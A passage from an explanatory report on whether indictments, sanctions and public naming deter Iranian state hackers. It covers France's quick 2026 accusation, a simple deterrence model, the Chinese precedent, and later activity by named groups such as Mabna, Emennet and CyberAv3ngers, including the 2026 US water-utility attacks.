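Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, welcomed the plan. He told Poireault that governments too often accuse an attacker and then do nothing, so hackers learn that an attack has almost no consequences for them.

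### Was France faster than the United States?

France took four weeks to accuse Iran and request warrants. The United States has sometimes made accusations faster, but it has usually taken longer to act against particular people. In December 2023, American agencies took no more than about ten days to blame the IRGC for the attacks on water utilities. In October 2020, about a day after threatening emails to voters became public, officials accused Iran of sending them.

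| Attack | First formal measure | Time from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | France opens a judicial investigation and requests warrants | 4 weeks |
| Albanian government, July 2022 | US sanctions on the MOIS and its minister | 8 weeks |
| US water utilities, November 2023 | US sanctions on six officials | About 10 weeks |
| Trump campaign, May 2024 | US charges against three men | About 4 months |
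| *Charlie Hebdo*, January 2023 | EU sanctions on Emennet | 3 years 2 months |

The comparison makes France look faster than it was, because a judicial investigation starts a criminal case, while an American indictment comes after investigators have gathered enough evidence to charge someone. The FBI may have opened its own investigations just as quickly, but it seldom announces them. It is also easier to respond quickly to sabotage than to espionage, because victims notice sabotage at once.

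Four weeks is still remarkable for France, which used to avoid publicly blaming foreign governments. In May 2025, in response to Russian attacks, President Macron announced that France would make such accusations systematically (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie*, 2025). In July 2026, France and the EU accused a Russian intelligence unit of espionage on the same day (CERT-FR, *Targeting and Compromise of French Entities Using the Turla Intrusion Set*, 2026). The agencies therefore had recent practice in making public accusations when hackers attacked the refrigerators.

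### What do allies add?

European arrest warrants and travel bans make it harder for a hacker to travel. If the French judge issues a European Arrest Warrant, police in the other 26 EU countries must arrest the suspect if they find him, and their courts can refuse to hand him over only on limited grounds. An American extradition request usually takes longer and gives governments more opportunities to refuse. However, an EU travel ban can prevent an arrest, because a suspect who cannot get a visa will not reach the airport where police could arrest him.

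American sanctions might deter young programmers who want to work abroad, and European measures also leave them fewer other countries to go to. Someone who has given up on the United States may still hope for a job in Germany or Canada.

Allies also share evidence. French investigators recognised some of the tools from the Olympics attack because security companies and foreign agencies had already linked those tools to Emennet. American and Israeli agencies had described the attack in October 2024, two years before the French report. In July 2026, the FBI and its partners said that CyberAv3ngers and Shahid Kaveh were the same group, and France used the same identification in November.

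Iran can more easily dismiss an accusation as American hostility when the United States makes it alone. An accusation from France, supported by a French criminal investigation, may persuade governments that distrust Washington, particularly if other EU members approve sanctions after examining the evidence. But agreement among allies confirms less if they all rely on the same intelligence. A French trial would be a better test, because judges would have to explain in public why they believed the evidence.

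## How is naming hackers supposed to deter them?

Supporters of naming hackers expect it to make hacking for Iran less attractive. Once prosecutors name a hacker, he risks arrest if he travels, may lose the chance to work abroad, and knows that foreign investigators have identified him. These consequences could plausibly deter a contractor who hopes to leave Iran. They matter less to an officer who plans to stay, and very little to the government that gives the orders.

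### A simple model

John Carlin, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, told an audience at Harvard in December 2015 that "we must fundamentally change our adversaries' cost-benefit analysis". Economists and criminologists often write that calculation as an inequality. Punishment should deter an attack when:

p × C × d > G

Here p is the probability of punishment, C is the harm the punishment would do to the attacker, and G is what he expects to gain. The factor d discounts for delay, because people care less about a penalty that is years away. If a penalty loses 20 per cent of its deterrent effect with each year of delay, d is 0.8 after one year and about 0.51 after three.

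The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. They assume a delay of three years.

| Attacker | Punishment | Probability (p) | Cost (C) | Expected cost (p × C × d) | Expected gain (G) | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRGC officer | Arrest abroad and prison | 2% | $500,000 | $5,120 | $15,000 | No |
| Contractor who hopes to emigrate | Loss of a career abroad | 30% | $150,000 | $23,040 | $20,000 | Yes |
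| Government | Embarrassment and extra sanctions | 50% | $5 million | $1.28 million | $50 million | No |

The officer's 2 per cent chance of arrest is close to the arrest rate among alleged Iranian state hackers. It overstates his risk, because that rate covers only people whom prosecutors have identified. To deter him, the United States would have to raise the probability to about 6 per cent, but he can bring it close to zero by staying at home. The contractor faces a much milder punishment than prison but is far more likely to suffer it, because he can be punished without being caught. The penalty on the government would have to be about 39 times larger to change its decision.

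The contractor's decision is close, so a small change can reverse it. If he expects charges to take four years instead of three, the expected cost falls to about $18,400 and he takes the job.

An officer may face punishment at home if he refuses an order, which gives him another reason to obey. Just Security's *Deterrence by Indictment?* noted that one of the men charged in March 2016 allegedly earned credit towards his compulsory military service by attacking American banks. Hackers also act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the real one. The law professor Chimène Keitner, in *Attribution by Indictment* (2019), suggested that uncertainty could itself deter hackers, because they cannot be sure how much the Americans know or which countries would hand them over.

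A penalty can make an offence more acceptable. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) cites an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, where fines for collecting children late led more parents to arrive late. The parents had come to treat the fine as a price. An intelligence service could come to see indictments the same way if their only effect is to stop a few employees from taking holidays abroad.

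### The cost of delay

In *Games States Play in Cyberspace* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Zhanna Malekos Smith asked whether an indictment loses value as a signal when it comes more than a year after the attack. Her example was the October 2020 case against six Russian military intelligence officers, whom prosecutors accused of attacking Ukraine's electric grid in 2015 and 2016 and releasing the destructive NotPetya malware in 2017, among other things. On average, the charges came about three years after the crimes.

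She also argued that slow charges could encourage larger attacks. She compared governments to the children in a psychology experiment who could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait 15 minutes and get two. A government that expects no charges for years may decide to spend that time on a bigger operation.

Discounting explains why a late charge deters less, but not why a government would choose a larger attack. That conclusion holds only if large and small attacks carry about the same penalty. This is roughly true when the police cannot arrest anyone, because a hacker who already cannot leave Iran is no worse off for stealing ten times as much data.

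In the Iranian cases, the gap between the last alleged act and the charges has ranged from about a month to more than eight years. Hinck and Maurer urged prosecutors to unseal charges as soon as possible, while the response can still serve foreign policy. But charging sooner leaves less time to build evidence. James Lewis wrote for CSIS in 2016 that the Justice Department prepares each case as if it were going to trial. This slows the response, but he thought the evidence it produced was compelling and perhaps even frightening to the accused.

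The US military has tried a faster method, which is to warn hackers privately. Before the 2018 congressional elections, US Cyber Command sent Russian operatives emails, pop-ups and text messages, telling them that it knew their real names and that they should not interfere. Such a warning can reach a hacker while he is still at work, but it does not stop him travelling or give his victims a public explanation.

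### Costs that do not depend on an arrest

Carlin argued that public accusation alone could deter hackers because, like other thieves, they are valuable only if they can get in and out without being caught. He called anonymity "the key to their livelihood" and said that exposure also creates a problem for a hacker's business associates. This argument fits a freelancer with many clients better than it fits most Iranian contractors, because the IRGC already knows who its contractors are and may not mind that the United States knows too.

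Exposure could still damage the relationship between a contractor and the state. Hinck and Maurer thought that security services might stop hiring hackers who had been publicly named, and that other hackers might refuse to work for them. In November 2017 the United States charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company that researchers had linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Boyusec disbanded a month later. Nobody has shown that its hackers stopped working for the ministry, so the charges may have had little effect beyond closing the company.

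Travel restrictions are a more certain penalty. Lewis told Malekos Smith that the Russian government "hates" indictments and regularly warns its indicted hackers not to travel abroad. The warnings show that Moscow takes the risk of arrest seriously, but they also make arrests less likely.

Naming a few people can expose many more. Hinck and Maurer recount that after Western governments published the names of several Russian military intelligence officers in October 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used the names to find 305 possible colleagues in a vehicle registration list. A unit that fears this kind of exposure has to spend time on secrecy instead of hacking.

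The Justice Department has said that it wants hackers to feel watched. "Our goal is to send a message that we can catch you", Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said in November 2018, according to E&E News. But hackers can also learn from what the department publishes. Machtiger says a journalist worked out that the photographs on the FBI's wanted posters for the six Russians had probably come from FindClone, a Russian website that matches faces to social media profiles. Russian intelligence could respond by removing its officers' pictures from the internet. Hackers who escape charges may also conclude that the Americans never noticed their methods, and keep using them.

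### Does shame work?

Lewis doubted that shame alone would influence Tehran. "Iran's leaders do not burst into tears when they are named", he wrote. He argued that naming must be backed by consequences, or at least the threat of them.

*Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022), a UCLA doctoral dissertation, makes the most detailed argument for shame as a deterrent. It studies "bare indictments," Nguyen's term for charges against people in countries that have no extradition treaty with the United States. She theorizes that such a charge brings social penalties even without an arrest, because it publicly labels the hacker a criminal. In her view, it also embarrasses his government, much as an employee's crime embarrasses an employer.

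Nguyen tested the theory on cases from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. She used the attackers' behaviour to judge whether they mainly wanted status, thrills or money. She found that charges tend to deter attackers who want status, because being labelled criminals keeps them from getting it. Charges can also outweigh the thrill of hacking. But charges tend not to deter attackers who want money, such as North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals to raise revenue for the state.

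One of Nguyen's Iranian cases shows how much her argument depends on judging motives correctly. In November 2018 prosecutors charged Savandi and Mansouri over SamSam, ransomware that had hit the city of Atlanta, the port of San Diego and several hospitals. Nguyen treats the two men as thrill-seekers and finds that the attacks stopped immediately after the charges became public. But they demanded Bitcoin from their victims, so money is at least as likely a motive. If they were after money, the case counts against her claim that charges rarely deter hackers who are.

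The attacks may have stopped because the hackers could no longer easily spend what they stole, rather than because they were shamed. When the hackers were named, the Treasury also sanctioned the two Iranians accused of exchanging the ransom money.

Nguyen also argues that imposing sanctions too early can weaken an indictment, because the Treasury can no longer threaten to impose them. If so, this is a problem for American policy towards Iran, since the United States often announces charges and sanctions on the same day. But sanctions on one man can still serve as a warning to his colleagues.

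The theory also depends on hackers caring what Americans think of them. A hacker may care more about his reputation among his colleagues in Tehran, and an American wanted poster could improve it. According to prosecutors, Iranian officials honoured Ajily, a defendant in the Vermont software case, with certificates for his work.

### Setting rules for governments

Charges might also deter hacking by helping to establish which kinds are unacceptable. If enough governments agree on a rule, a country that breaks it may face condemnation and sanctions from many governments instead of just one. In the model, this increases the penalty for the government, the attacker that ordinary charges affect least.

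Some of these rules are already written down. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. Hinck and Maurer point out that an indictment can make such a broad rule more concrete by describing particular acts that break it. But only two of the 24 cases they studied, both against Iranians, concerned attacks on critical infrastructure. One was about the flooding of bank websites and the other about the SamSam ransomware.

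Keitner thought the governments accused of hacking were fairly resistant to public shaming. She suggested the most important audience for an indictment might be American allies and the public. When other countries support the accusation, they build a shared understanding of what states may not do. This is a slow way to change Iran's behaviour, and it depends on allies being willing to act.

A rule also has to be clear enough to follow. Machtiger sorted 14 indictments of state-linked hackers by the hackers' employers, the purpose of the operation, the target and the crimes charged. He found no clear policy on whom the United States charges or for what, and thought the indictments probably had minimal deterrent effect. He added that some state hacking, like traditional spying, probably cannot be deterred.

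His remedy was a public rule that prosecutors would always charge hackers who are not government employees. They would charge government employees only if the operation went beyond legitimate state activity, such as ordinary espionage, and harmed American individuals or private organisations. A contractor who stole emails from the State Department would therefore face charges, but an IRGC officer who did the same would not. Machtiger had gone further in 2020, arguing in Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* that the United States should stop indicting foreign state hackers.

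### The Justice Department and its critics

Rosenstein made the government's case most directly in March 2018, when he announced the first charges against the Mabna Institute. He said the charges would have a deterrent effect on both the accused and everyone else. When a reporter asked for evidence, he answered, "You don't see the attacks that have been deterred", according to Nextgov's *The Big Message in the Iranian Cyber Indictments* (2018).

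He was right that successful deterrence leaves little trace, but he could have given the same answer if the charges had deterred nobody. In the bank case, for example, prosecutors unsealed the charges in March 2016, nearly three years after the attacks had ended in about May 2013. Just Security pointed out at the time that new attacks on the banks would clearly show that deterrence had failed, but that continued quiet would prove very little.

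The best-known critics are the law professor Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams, a China specialist at Yale. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), they called the policy "a magnificent failure", judged by its stated aims and the public record. They compared the harm to the accused, mainly embarrassment and lost travel, with the billions of dollars that China gained from stolen secrets. They could not see how such minor harm to individuals would change a government's decision.

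They also argued that naming hackers without punishing them can invite more attacks, because every other government learns that the United States knows about the theft and cannot stop it. They asked readers to imagine a government that responded to billions of dollars of burglaries by proudly indicting a few burglars and catching almost none.

Justice Department officials have argued nearly the opposite, that if prosecutors did not charge state hackers, other hackers would conclude that they could act with impunity. Which side is right probably depends on how much the public already knows. Everyone could see that the bank websites were down, so naming the culprits revealed no new weakness. When a victim has kept a theft secret, an indictment reveals both the loss and the lack of a stronger response.

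Carlin's best reply to the critics is that charges were never supposed to work alone. In the introduction to a law review article, which Wittes (2016) reproduced in *John Carlin on "Detect, Disrupt, Deter"*, he described prosecution as one part of a strategy that also included sanctions, diplomacy and intelligence operations. He acknowledged that successful operations were still few compared with the size of the problem. Combining these measures makes the policy more plausible but harder to test, since any improvement could have come from something other than prosecution.

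Hinck and Maurer's study gives the critics some support. They collected 24 cases that the Justice Department had unsealed since 2014, involving 93 foreigners. Prosecutors had tied these people to state hacking or influence operations, or the researchers had reason to link them to a state. The United States had arrested only 6 per cent of them. In a broader count, the Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) found 120 people charged, 66 with state backing and 54 ordinary criminals.

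Hinck and Maurer concluded that charges did not appear to hurt governments enough to make them stop hacking. They recommended treating state hacking like organised crime, which the police try to contain without expecting to end it. By that standard, an indictment can be worthwhile if it makes hacking slower or more expensive, even when the attacks continue. They could not measure that effect because they did not compare the charged groups with similar groups that were not charged.

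CrowdStrike's 2019 threat report found no sign that several groups named in American indictments had become less active, according to TechTarget.

### The Chinese precedent

Supporters of indictments most often point to China. In 2012, two senior American officials took Beijing proof that the Chinese military was hacking American companies. In May 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. It was the first such American case against another state's personnel. Keitner writes that China accused the Americans of fabricating the facts and pulled out of a joint working group on cyber issues.

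A month later, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find valuable files on American military aircraft. His arrest attracted little publicity. But Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials considered it even more significant than the charges against the five officers, whom nobody could arrest.

In April 2015 President Obama signed the order on sanctions for cyberattacks, and before President Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, American officials threatened to use it against China. During the visit, both countries promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give their companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying on each other's governments. The G20 group of large economies adopted a similar rule in November.

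Security companies reported a sharp decline in Chinese theft from American businesses. Lewis believed the 2014 charges contributed significantly to China's decision to make the promise. Nguyen goes further, arguing that the decline began around the time of the charges, more than a year before the promise. If so, the promise cannot have caused the early part of the decline.

Goldsmith and Williams thought there were better explanations than American pressure for the drop in observed Chinese hacking. The hackers had become better at hiding, so researchers may have seen less of what they did. Xi was also centralising power and fighting corruption, which meant cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. These changes happened in the same years as the American pressure, so the timing doesn't show what caused the drop.

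The improvement did not last. By late 2017 researchers were reporting more theft, now mainly by the Ministry of State Security instead of the army. In December 2018 the United States charged two hackers linked to the ministry over a 12-year campaign and formally accused China of breaking its promise. Twelve allies issued their own statements. After new charges in 2020 over the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax, Williams wrote in Brookings' *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers* that the strategy still looked like a failure as a deterrent.

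In the Chinese case, charges, an arrest and a credible threat of sanctions together probably helped to win a promise from a government that wanted to avoid a trade dispute. They may also have helped to reduce one kind of hacking for two or three years.

### Why Iran may respond differently

Even this modest success would be hard to repeat with Iran. New sanctions could have damaged China's huge trade with the United States. Iran had already lost most of its American trade, so the threat of more sanctions was weaker. Just Security suggested in 2016 that cyber sanctions might have more effect if the nuclear agreement led the United States to lift other restrictions. But President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and brought the restrictions back.

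The United States also made a specific request of China, which was to stop stealing business secrets for its companies. Beijing could do that and continue ordinary espionage. Iranian hackers have been accused of sabotage, propaganda, extortion and research theft, as well as spying, and Hinck and Maurer found no clear pattern in the charges against them. It is harder to negotiate an end to such varied activities.

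Some Iranian attacks are a response to pressure. Analysts saw the attacks on American banks as retaliation for sanctions and for Stuxnet. If Iran hacks partly to show that it can hit back, a heavier punishment gives it more reason to attack again as well as more to lose, and the simple model no longer clearly predicts whether the punishment will deter it.

Xi could also make the Chinese army keep his promise. An Iranian president has much less control over the IRGC. The United States and Iran also have no diplomatic relations, and they went to war in February 2026. Carlin drew a limited lesson from China, saying it showed that accusation alone can deter "when you are talking about world powers operating in the global community".

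Individual Iranians may be easier to influence than their government. Contractors usually have more freedom than officers to turn down work, and many Chinese defendants were officers. Hinck and Maurer thought it was too early to say whether losing the chance to travel and work abroad would make it harder for Iran to recruit talented young hackers.

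## What did the named hackers do next?

The Iranian groups the United States has named mostly kept hacking. In each case below, a government, security company or news agency traced new activity to the same group within about 14 months. American and French officials say at least four people on the US sanctions list also stayed in hacking work. Outsiders know much less about the others, and some may have quit.

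These cases test specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on those who receive it. A new accusation against the same person is the best evidence that a penalty failed. More often, though, investigators can recognise a group by its servers, software or choice of targets but cannot tell which of its staff took part.

### The Mabna Institute

The phishing of universities hardly paused after American prosecutors charged nine men over it in March 2018. About two weeks later PhishLabs, a security company that had been tracking the campaign, reported that the phishing was continuing. In August another security company, Secureworks, found more than 300 fake websites and login pages imitating 76 universities in 14 countries. The hackers had registered many of the web addresses between May and August, after the charges.

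The hackers were back for the next academic year. Secureworks found that they had targeted more than 60 universities in July and August 2019, bringing the total to at least 380 in over 30 countries. It concluded that neither the charges nor repeated exposure had changed how the group worked. In October 2020 a third company, Malwarebytes, found some of the fake pages on servers in Iran. The group may have put them there in response to pressure, since Western police cannot seize servers in Iran. But a university's security staff are more likely to notice a login page hosted there.

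The companies linked these attacks to Mabna by their methods, targets and similarities between the servers. This is fairly good evidence that the same operation continued, but it does not show who worked on it. Prosecutors have not identified anyone either. Their August 2026 indictment still dates the university campaign to 2013–2017, so they have not publicly accused the original nine of phishing universities after being named.

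The United States charged Behzad Mesri in November 2017 and sanctioned him in March 2018, then did both again in February 2019. Starks reported that the Treasury alleges Mesri personally helped to lead the team that has hacked American companies for the MOIS since at least late 2023. If that is right, he was attacking American targets more than four years after the last of those measures.

Mesri also seems to have left a company linked to the IRGC's Shahid Shushtari and gone to work for the MOIS. An investigator who watched only the IRGC's hackers might have thought he had retired.

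The Treasury has not published its evidence against Mesri, and no court has tested it. Greig reports that several members of the team also allegedly attacked Iranian companies or stole cryptocurrency from local owners. People who can make money this way at home have less to fear from losing the chance of a career abroad.

### Emennet Pasargad

The Treasury first sanctioned Net Peygard Samavat in February 2019. The company then renamed itself Emennet Pasargad, according to the Treasury, to escape the sanctions. In November 2021 prosecutors charged two of its employees, Kazemi and Kashian, over interference in the 2020 election. The Treasury sanctioned both men the same day, along with the company and its manager, Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar.

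Fourteen months later, in January 2023, hackers calling themselves Holy Souls claimed to have data on more than 200,000 customers of the newspaper *Charlie Hebdo* and offered it for 20 bitcoin, then worth about $340,000. The newspaper had just published cartoons mocking Iran's supreme leader. Microsoft blamed Emennet for the attack within about a month, and the EU and France have since agreed.

According to Martin, French investigators also linked the unit to an earlier plan to target *Charlie Hebdo* in 2020, after the newspaper reprinted cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. The American charges may have delayed an attack, but they did not make the unit give up the idea.

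Martin reported that in summer 2024 the unit broke into a French company that manages video screens, planning to show images condemning Israeli athletes' participation in the Olympics. The plan failed because the company noticed in time, not because the threat of arrest deterred the hackers.

By then the unit was working through another company, Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan, which could deal with foreign businesses that would have turned Emennet away.

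Shirinkar apparently kept his job. In December 2025, four years after the Treasury had sanctioned him as Emennet's manager, the State Department offered a reward for information about him and said he was still planning the unit's operations. France and the EU blamed the organisation for the later attacks, so it is unclear whether Kazemi or Kashian was still there.

### Shahid Kaveh

Shahid Kaveh became more dangerous after the United States sanctioned its commanders. According to *CyberAv3ngers Targeting the U.S. Water Utilities and ICS*, a summary by the security company Ampcus Cyber, the group's persona CyberAv3ngers claimed between 2020 and 2022 to have disrupted Israeli infrastructure but offered no technical evidence. The attacks on water utilities that began in November 2023 were real but simple. The hackers logged in to exposed controllers with the manufacturer's default passwords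 and put an anti-Israel message on the screens.

The sanctions came in February 2024. Ampcus Cyber says CyberAv3ngers used its own malware, IOControl, against devices such as security cameras and fuel-management systems in 2024 and 2025. WaterISAC's *A Deep Dive into the Iranian-Backed CyberAv3ngers* (2025), a notice to water utilities, quoted Wired magazine's judgement that the group had been Iran's most active hackers of industrial systems over the previous 18 months, 14 of which came after the sanctions.

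On 30 November 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The hackers had spent 18 months assembling a changing set of more than 65 rented servers, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). They equipped the servers with the commercial software engineers use to program industrial controllers.

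The group had rented some of these servers more than two years before American agencies first warned of the campaign in April 2026, so the earliest rentals date from early 2024 or before, around the time of the sanctions. The war that began in February 2026 may explain why Iran used the servers when it did, but it cannot explain why the group started preparing them.

The attacks needed no special malware. Utilities often connect controllers to the internet so that staff can adjust them remotely. The hackers look for controllers that anyone can reach, then connect to them, probably with ordinary engineering software, so the connection can look like a technician's. They can then copy, change or delete the controller's program and alter the readings that operators see. In 2023 the group mainly defaced screens, but Unit 42 found that it had moved on to tampering with safety controls.

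Unit 42 made its identification without a confession or an arrest, and a security company can misjudge who is behind a set of servers. But French and American agencies have also linked CyberAv3ngers to recent attacks on industrial equipment. According to the French agencies, the two sanctioned commanders France named in November 2026, Hamid Reza and Mahdi Lashgarian, were still in their posts nearly three years after the Treasury listed them.

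In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a small British power plant for four days. Nobody lost power, according to Greig. A security specialist at Nozomi Networks called it a "major escalation" from attacks on water utilities, because a hacker who reaches the controls of a turbine or boiler can create a serious safety risk. The press reports blamed Iran in general, so the incident is weaker evidence about Shahid Kaveh than the Unit 42 study is.

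### The American water attacks of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 American agencies updated their warning about hackers affiliated with Iran. The hackers had started with Rockwell Automation controllers and were now also attacking Schneider Electric and Siemens equipment. According to the security company IOActive (2026), they had changed a controller's program at one American site to disable alarms and safety shutdowns, so that a dangerous fault could develop without the operators knowing.

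Four days later, attackers began to hit water systems in Minnesota, targeting more than 30 on 26 and 27 July. By 30 July the FBI had reports of similar incidents in at least seven states, and some of the incidents had "degraded water operations". The number of states had risen to at least 12 by 4 August, according to unnamed sources in ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026).

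In late August, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect utilities, gave the first national count. The agency said hackers had targeted more than 100 water and wastewater systems in July, as TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reported.

Most of these incidents did not interrupt the water supply. Minnesota's state IT agency said it called a system "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not service had suffered. Michigan's state police said all the affected systems in the state had kept operating safely. In other places, CISA said, the hackers locked operators out by changing passwords and disconnected controllers by changing their network addresses. Some communities had to boil their water, and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand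 for long periods.

The known victims were mostly small rural utilities in Minnesota, Michigan, Georgia, South Dakota and New Jersey, according to a Register report reproduced in Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). John Gallagher, an executive at the security company Viakoo, estimated that the 100 systems were about 0.5 per cent of American water utilities, and worried that the hackers were practising for a larger attack. CISA warned that big utilities were also at risk, because a supplier may have connected equipment to the internet through a cellular modem that nobody recorded.

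### Who attacked Minnesota?

At a cabinet meeting on 31 July, President Trump said he did not think Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota's government, which he called "grossly incompetent". He did not say who he thought the hackers were, and the White House declined to elaborate (Vicens, 2026, *Trump says Iran not to blame for Minnesota cyberattack*). Poor security could explain why the attacks succeeded, but it would not show who carried them out.

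Tim Walz, Minnesota's Democratic governor, replied that Trump "knows exactly who is responsible". He also said the Trump administration's cuts to CISA had left the country exposed.

Several officials disagreed with the president. Minnesota's intelligence-sharing centre found that the attacks "aligned" with the campaign federal agencies had linked to Iran, according to a memo Wired reported on. Unnamed federal and state officials told The New York Times that Iran was probably behind them. But the state IT agency said it had not determined who was responsible, according to ABC News' *Trump blames Minnesota governor, not Iran, for cyberattacks* (2026). CISA did not name a culprit when it published its count in late August.

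Similar methods are limited evidence of who carried out the attacks, because American agencies had been describing them publicly since April and other hackers could have copied them. Iran also had a motive, since it was at war with the United States. In *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Musheno (2026) called the attacks Iranian and said they had been "months in the making", which fits the long preparations Unit 42 described.

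Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, wrote that the group in Unit 42's report was also behind the earlier attacks on American water utilities and described its latest campaign as new. But the servers in the report had been in use for many months, so some of the activity may have been part of the summer attacks. Iran is the most likely culprit in Minnesota. Shahid Kaveh's involvement is plausible, but no government has publicly confirmed it.

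Trump may have had diplomatic reasons for his denial. He was negotiating with Iran and said two days later that a deal was "imminent", though he did not give the talks as his reason. Hackers have less to fear from American accusations if the president rejects them. In September, his own administration took a different position on the group by offering the reward for information on Amir Yaryab.

The Treasury's August 2026 sanctions may have been unrelated to the water attacks. The men it listed allegedly worked for the MOIS, while CyberAv3ngers belongs to the IRGC. The department did not immediately respond when Starks asked whether the men had been involved.

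### The Trump campaign hackers

In September 2024 prosecutors charged Masoud Jalili, Seyyed Ali Aghamiri and Yaser Balaghi with hacking Trump's presidential campaign. Someone using the name "Robert" had offered the stolen documents to journalists. In June 2025 Robert told Reuters that he had about 100 gigabytes of more emails and might sell them. He said they came from the accounts of Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, his adviser Roger Stone and others. CISA dismissed the threat as propaganda.

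A month earlier, Robert had told Reuters that he planned no more leaks, writing "I am retired, man." He contacted the news agency again after the 12-day war between Israel and Iran that June, during which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. If the charges had helped persuade him to stop, their effect had ended by then.

The name Robert connects the threats to the original operation, but the sender may have been one of the three defendants or a colleague who had taken over the account. The emails could have been stolen before the charges, so the threats do not prove that anyone hacked the president's aides again.

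The evidence that the defendants' wider group kept hacking is less direct. Google had linked attacks on the 2024 presidential campaigns to a group it calls APT42. In June 2025 the Israeli security company Check Point reported that hackers whose activity overlapped with APT42's were phishing Israeli journalists, security experts and computer science professors.

### Who carried on, and who went quiet?

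| Who was named | Date of naming | Later activity | Who reported it | What connects the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mabna Institute | March 2018 | Phishing of universities, 2018–2020 | Secureworks, Malwarebytes | Methods, targets and similar servers |
| Behzad Mesri | November 2017 to February 2019 | Leading a team that has hacked US companies since late 2023 | Treasury | Same person |
| Emennet Pasargad | November 2021 | *Charlie Hebdo*, 2023; Olympic screens, 2024 | Microsoft, the EU, France | Same organisation |
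| Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar | November 2021 | Planning operations, December 2025 | State Department | Same person |
| CyberAv3ngers | December 2023 | Attacks on US and British water and energy systems | Unit 42 | Same group |
| Hamid Reza and Mahdi Lashgarian | February 2024 | Still in command, November 2026 | France | Same people |
| Three men in the Trump campaign case | September 2024 | Threats to sell emails, June 2025 | Reuters | Same persona |

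In the main rounds of sanctions between 2018 and April 2024, the Treasury listed 75 people besides Iran's intelligence minister. Officials have accused four of them again, about 5 per cent, as the table shows. The actual number who carried on is probably much higher, because the other 71 include many ordinary staff of Rana, the MOIS front company, and governments seldom publish news about people at that level.

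Three of the four were senior enough for governments to keep watching them. Hamid Reza Lashgarian allegedly runs the cyber command, so he would give up a powerful position by leaving. A junior programmer could probably leave more easily, and few people outside Iran would notice.

Of the named hackers, Savandi and Mansouri, the two men charged over the SamSam ransomware, are the most likely to have stopped. But they were not known to work for the state, so they probably had no superiors who could order them to continue.

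The nine men in the original Mabna indictment may also have stopped. The dated allegations against them end before prosecutors named them, and none of them is among the hackers whom the Treasury accused in August 2026 of attacking American companies since 2023. If the charges scared them off, somebody else took over the phishing. But some of them may have carried on, and prosecutors may have lacked the evidence to add it to the case.

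Besides Shirinkar and the two Lashgarians, the Treasury sanctioned three IRGC-CEC officials in February 2024. They are similarly hard to trace, and may have retired, moved to a different post or continued the same work. A French report about attacks on France had no reason to cover them if they work on other countries.

Nima Golestaneh, the hacker pardoned in the 2016 prisoner swap, left Iran behind, but only after he was arrested. His case is weak evidence of whether a public accusation would have had the same effect if he had stayed in Iran.

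Quitting is much harder to detect than continued hacking. Security companies earn money and publicity by investigating attacks, which leave victims and computer records, but a resignation gives them nothing to investigate. An intelligence agency might learn of a resignation from an intercepted message, but would have little reason to announce it. The hacker may also want to avoid attention, since former colleagues could suspect him of disloyalty and the American charges stay open whether or not he keeps hacking.

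It is also easy to conclude wrongly that a hacker has stopped. He may have moved, as Emennet's staff apparently did, to a new company that investigators have not yet identified. A persona can fall silent for months and then return, as Robert did. The longer a person stays out of sight, the more likely he is to have quit, but outsiders can never be sure.

Even a confirmed resignation would not prove that the accusation caused it. People change jobs for ordinary reasons, and a conscript's military service ends anyway. If one in five programmers at a contractor left every year, only about a third of the original staff would remain after five years, even if no government had named any of them. The useful comparison would be with similar colleagues whom nobody had named, but they are difficult to identify because their names aren't public.

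OFAC announces when it removes someone from its sanctions list, so a removal would be public evidence that a hacker had quit. But a hacker who quits and stays in Iran is unlikely to risk petitioning for removal.

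## Has Iran as a whole hacked less or differently?

There is no good evidence that charges, sanctions and rewards have reduced Iranian hacking overall, though the public counts are too patchy to reveal a small effect. The biggest rises and falls in hacking since 2012 fit nuclear diplomacy and war much better than they fit legal action. Iranian hackers have changed their tools and company names after exposure, which probably slowed them down but did not stop them.

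### What the counts include

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists publicly known operations since 2005 that researchers suspect were state-sponsored. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together account for 77 per cent of them, but this combined figure does not show whether Iran's own hacking has risen or fallen. The Council warns that the list over-represents victims in English-speaking countries, and that intelligence agencies and security companies may not disclose what they know. The suspected attacker can also change. A 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde first looked like the work of jihadists, but months later it emerged that French intelligence suspected Russia.

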